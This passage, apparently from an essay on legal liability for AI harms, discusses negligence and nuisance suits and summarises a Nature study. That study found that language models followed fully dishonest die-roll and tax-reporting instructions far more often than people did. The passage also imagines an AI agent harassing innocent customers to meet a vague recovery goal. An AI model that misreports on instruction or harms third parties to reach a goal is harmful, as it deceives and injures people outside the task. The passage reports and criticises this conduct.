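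OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones. The fact that other companies had the same problem would be a weak defence to a negligence claim, even if it makes the suit seem unfair, because an entire industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although hardly any tugs carried them.

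Suing for public nuisance has an advantage over waiting for victims, because a court can order a company to remove a danger before it causes more harm. But these suits can be slow. California local governments began a nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2000 and reached a $305 million settlement only in 2019. AI companies will have replaced their models many times before a case that long ends. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

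### Dishonest delegation

Delegation can also change how people behave, which affects how far the law should trust their claims of innocence. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the roll of a die and reported the number, and higher numbers earned them more money. Some reported it themselves, while others had a machine do it.

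People's honesty depended heavily on how they instructed the machine. When people reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. When they wrote an explicit rule for the machine, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", about 75% were honest. When they only set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, between 12% and 16% were honest. Setting a goal let people profit from a lie without lying themselves or directly telling the machine to lie.

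The amount of cheating also depended on whether the agent was a person or a machine. Köbis and colleagues gave written instructions to people and to language models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions about 93% of the time. People did so about 42% of the time, even though they would have earned more by obeying. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% for models and 26% for people. General reminders about ethics did little to stop the models. An explicit ban on misreporting in the user's instructions worked best, but usually did not eliminate cheating.

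The results come from an online game with small stakes, and newer models may refuse more often. They also don't show that most managers who set vague goals hope for fraud. But they do suggest that a law that punishes only explicit orders to act dishonestly would reward vagueness. A bank manager who tells an agent to "maximise recovered losses" might benefit from its harassment of innocent customers and truthfully deny having ordered it. Human staff given the same hint would be more likely to refuse, or to testify about it later.

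Criminal law is poorly suited to holding people responsible for harm caused by machines because many offences require intent. Pagallo imagines a company that goes bankrupt after its directors follow an AI's mistaken evaluation. The bankruptcy looks fraudulent, but none of the directors intended fraud, so prosecutors could charge them only with a lesser offence. Convicting people of fraud without evidence of what they knew would be unjust, and it could repeat the pattern of blaming whichever human was closest to the machine.

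A legislator can make the organisation that set the goal pay for the harm, whatever its managers intended, and reserve personal punishment for people who knew what the agent was doing or deliberately avoided finding out. To help identify those people, a regulator should require firms to keep records of the instructions they gave, the limits they set and any warnings they received. A manager who prohibited harassment and checked for it would then have evidence of good faith, and one who set the goal as "maximum profit" would have to explain that choice.
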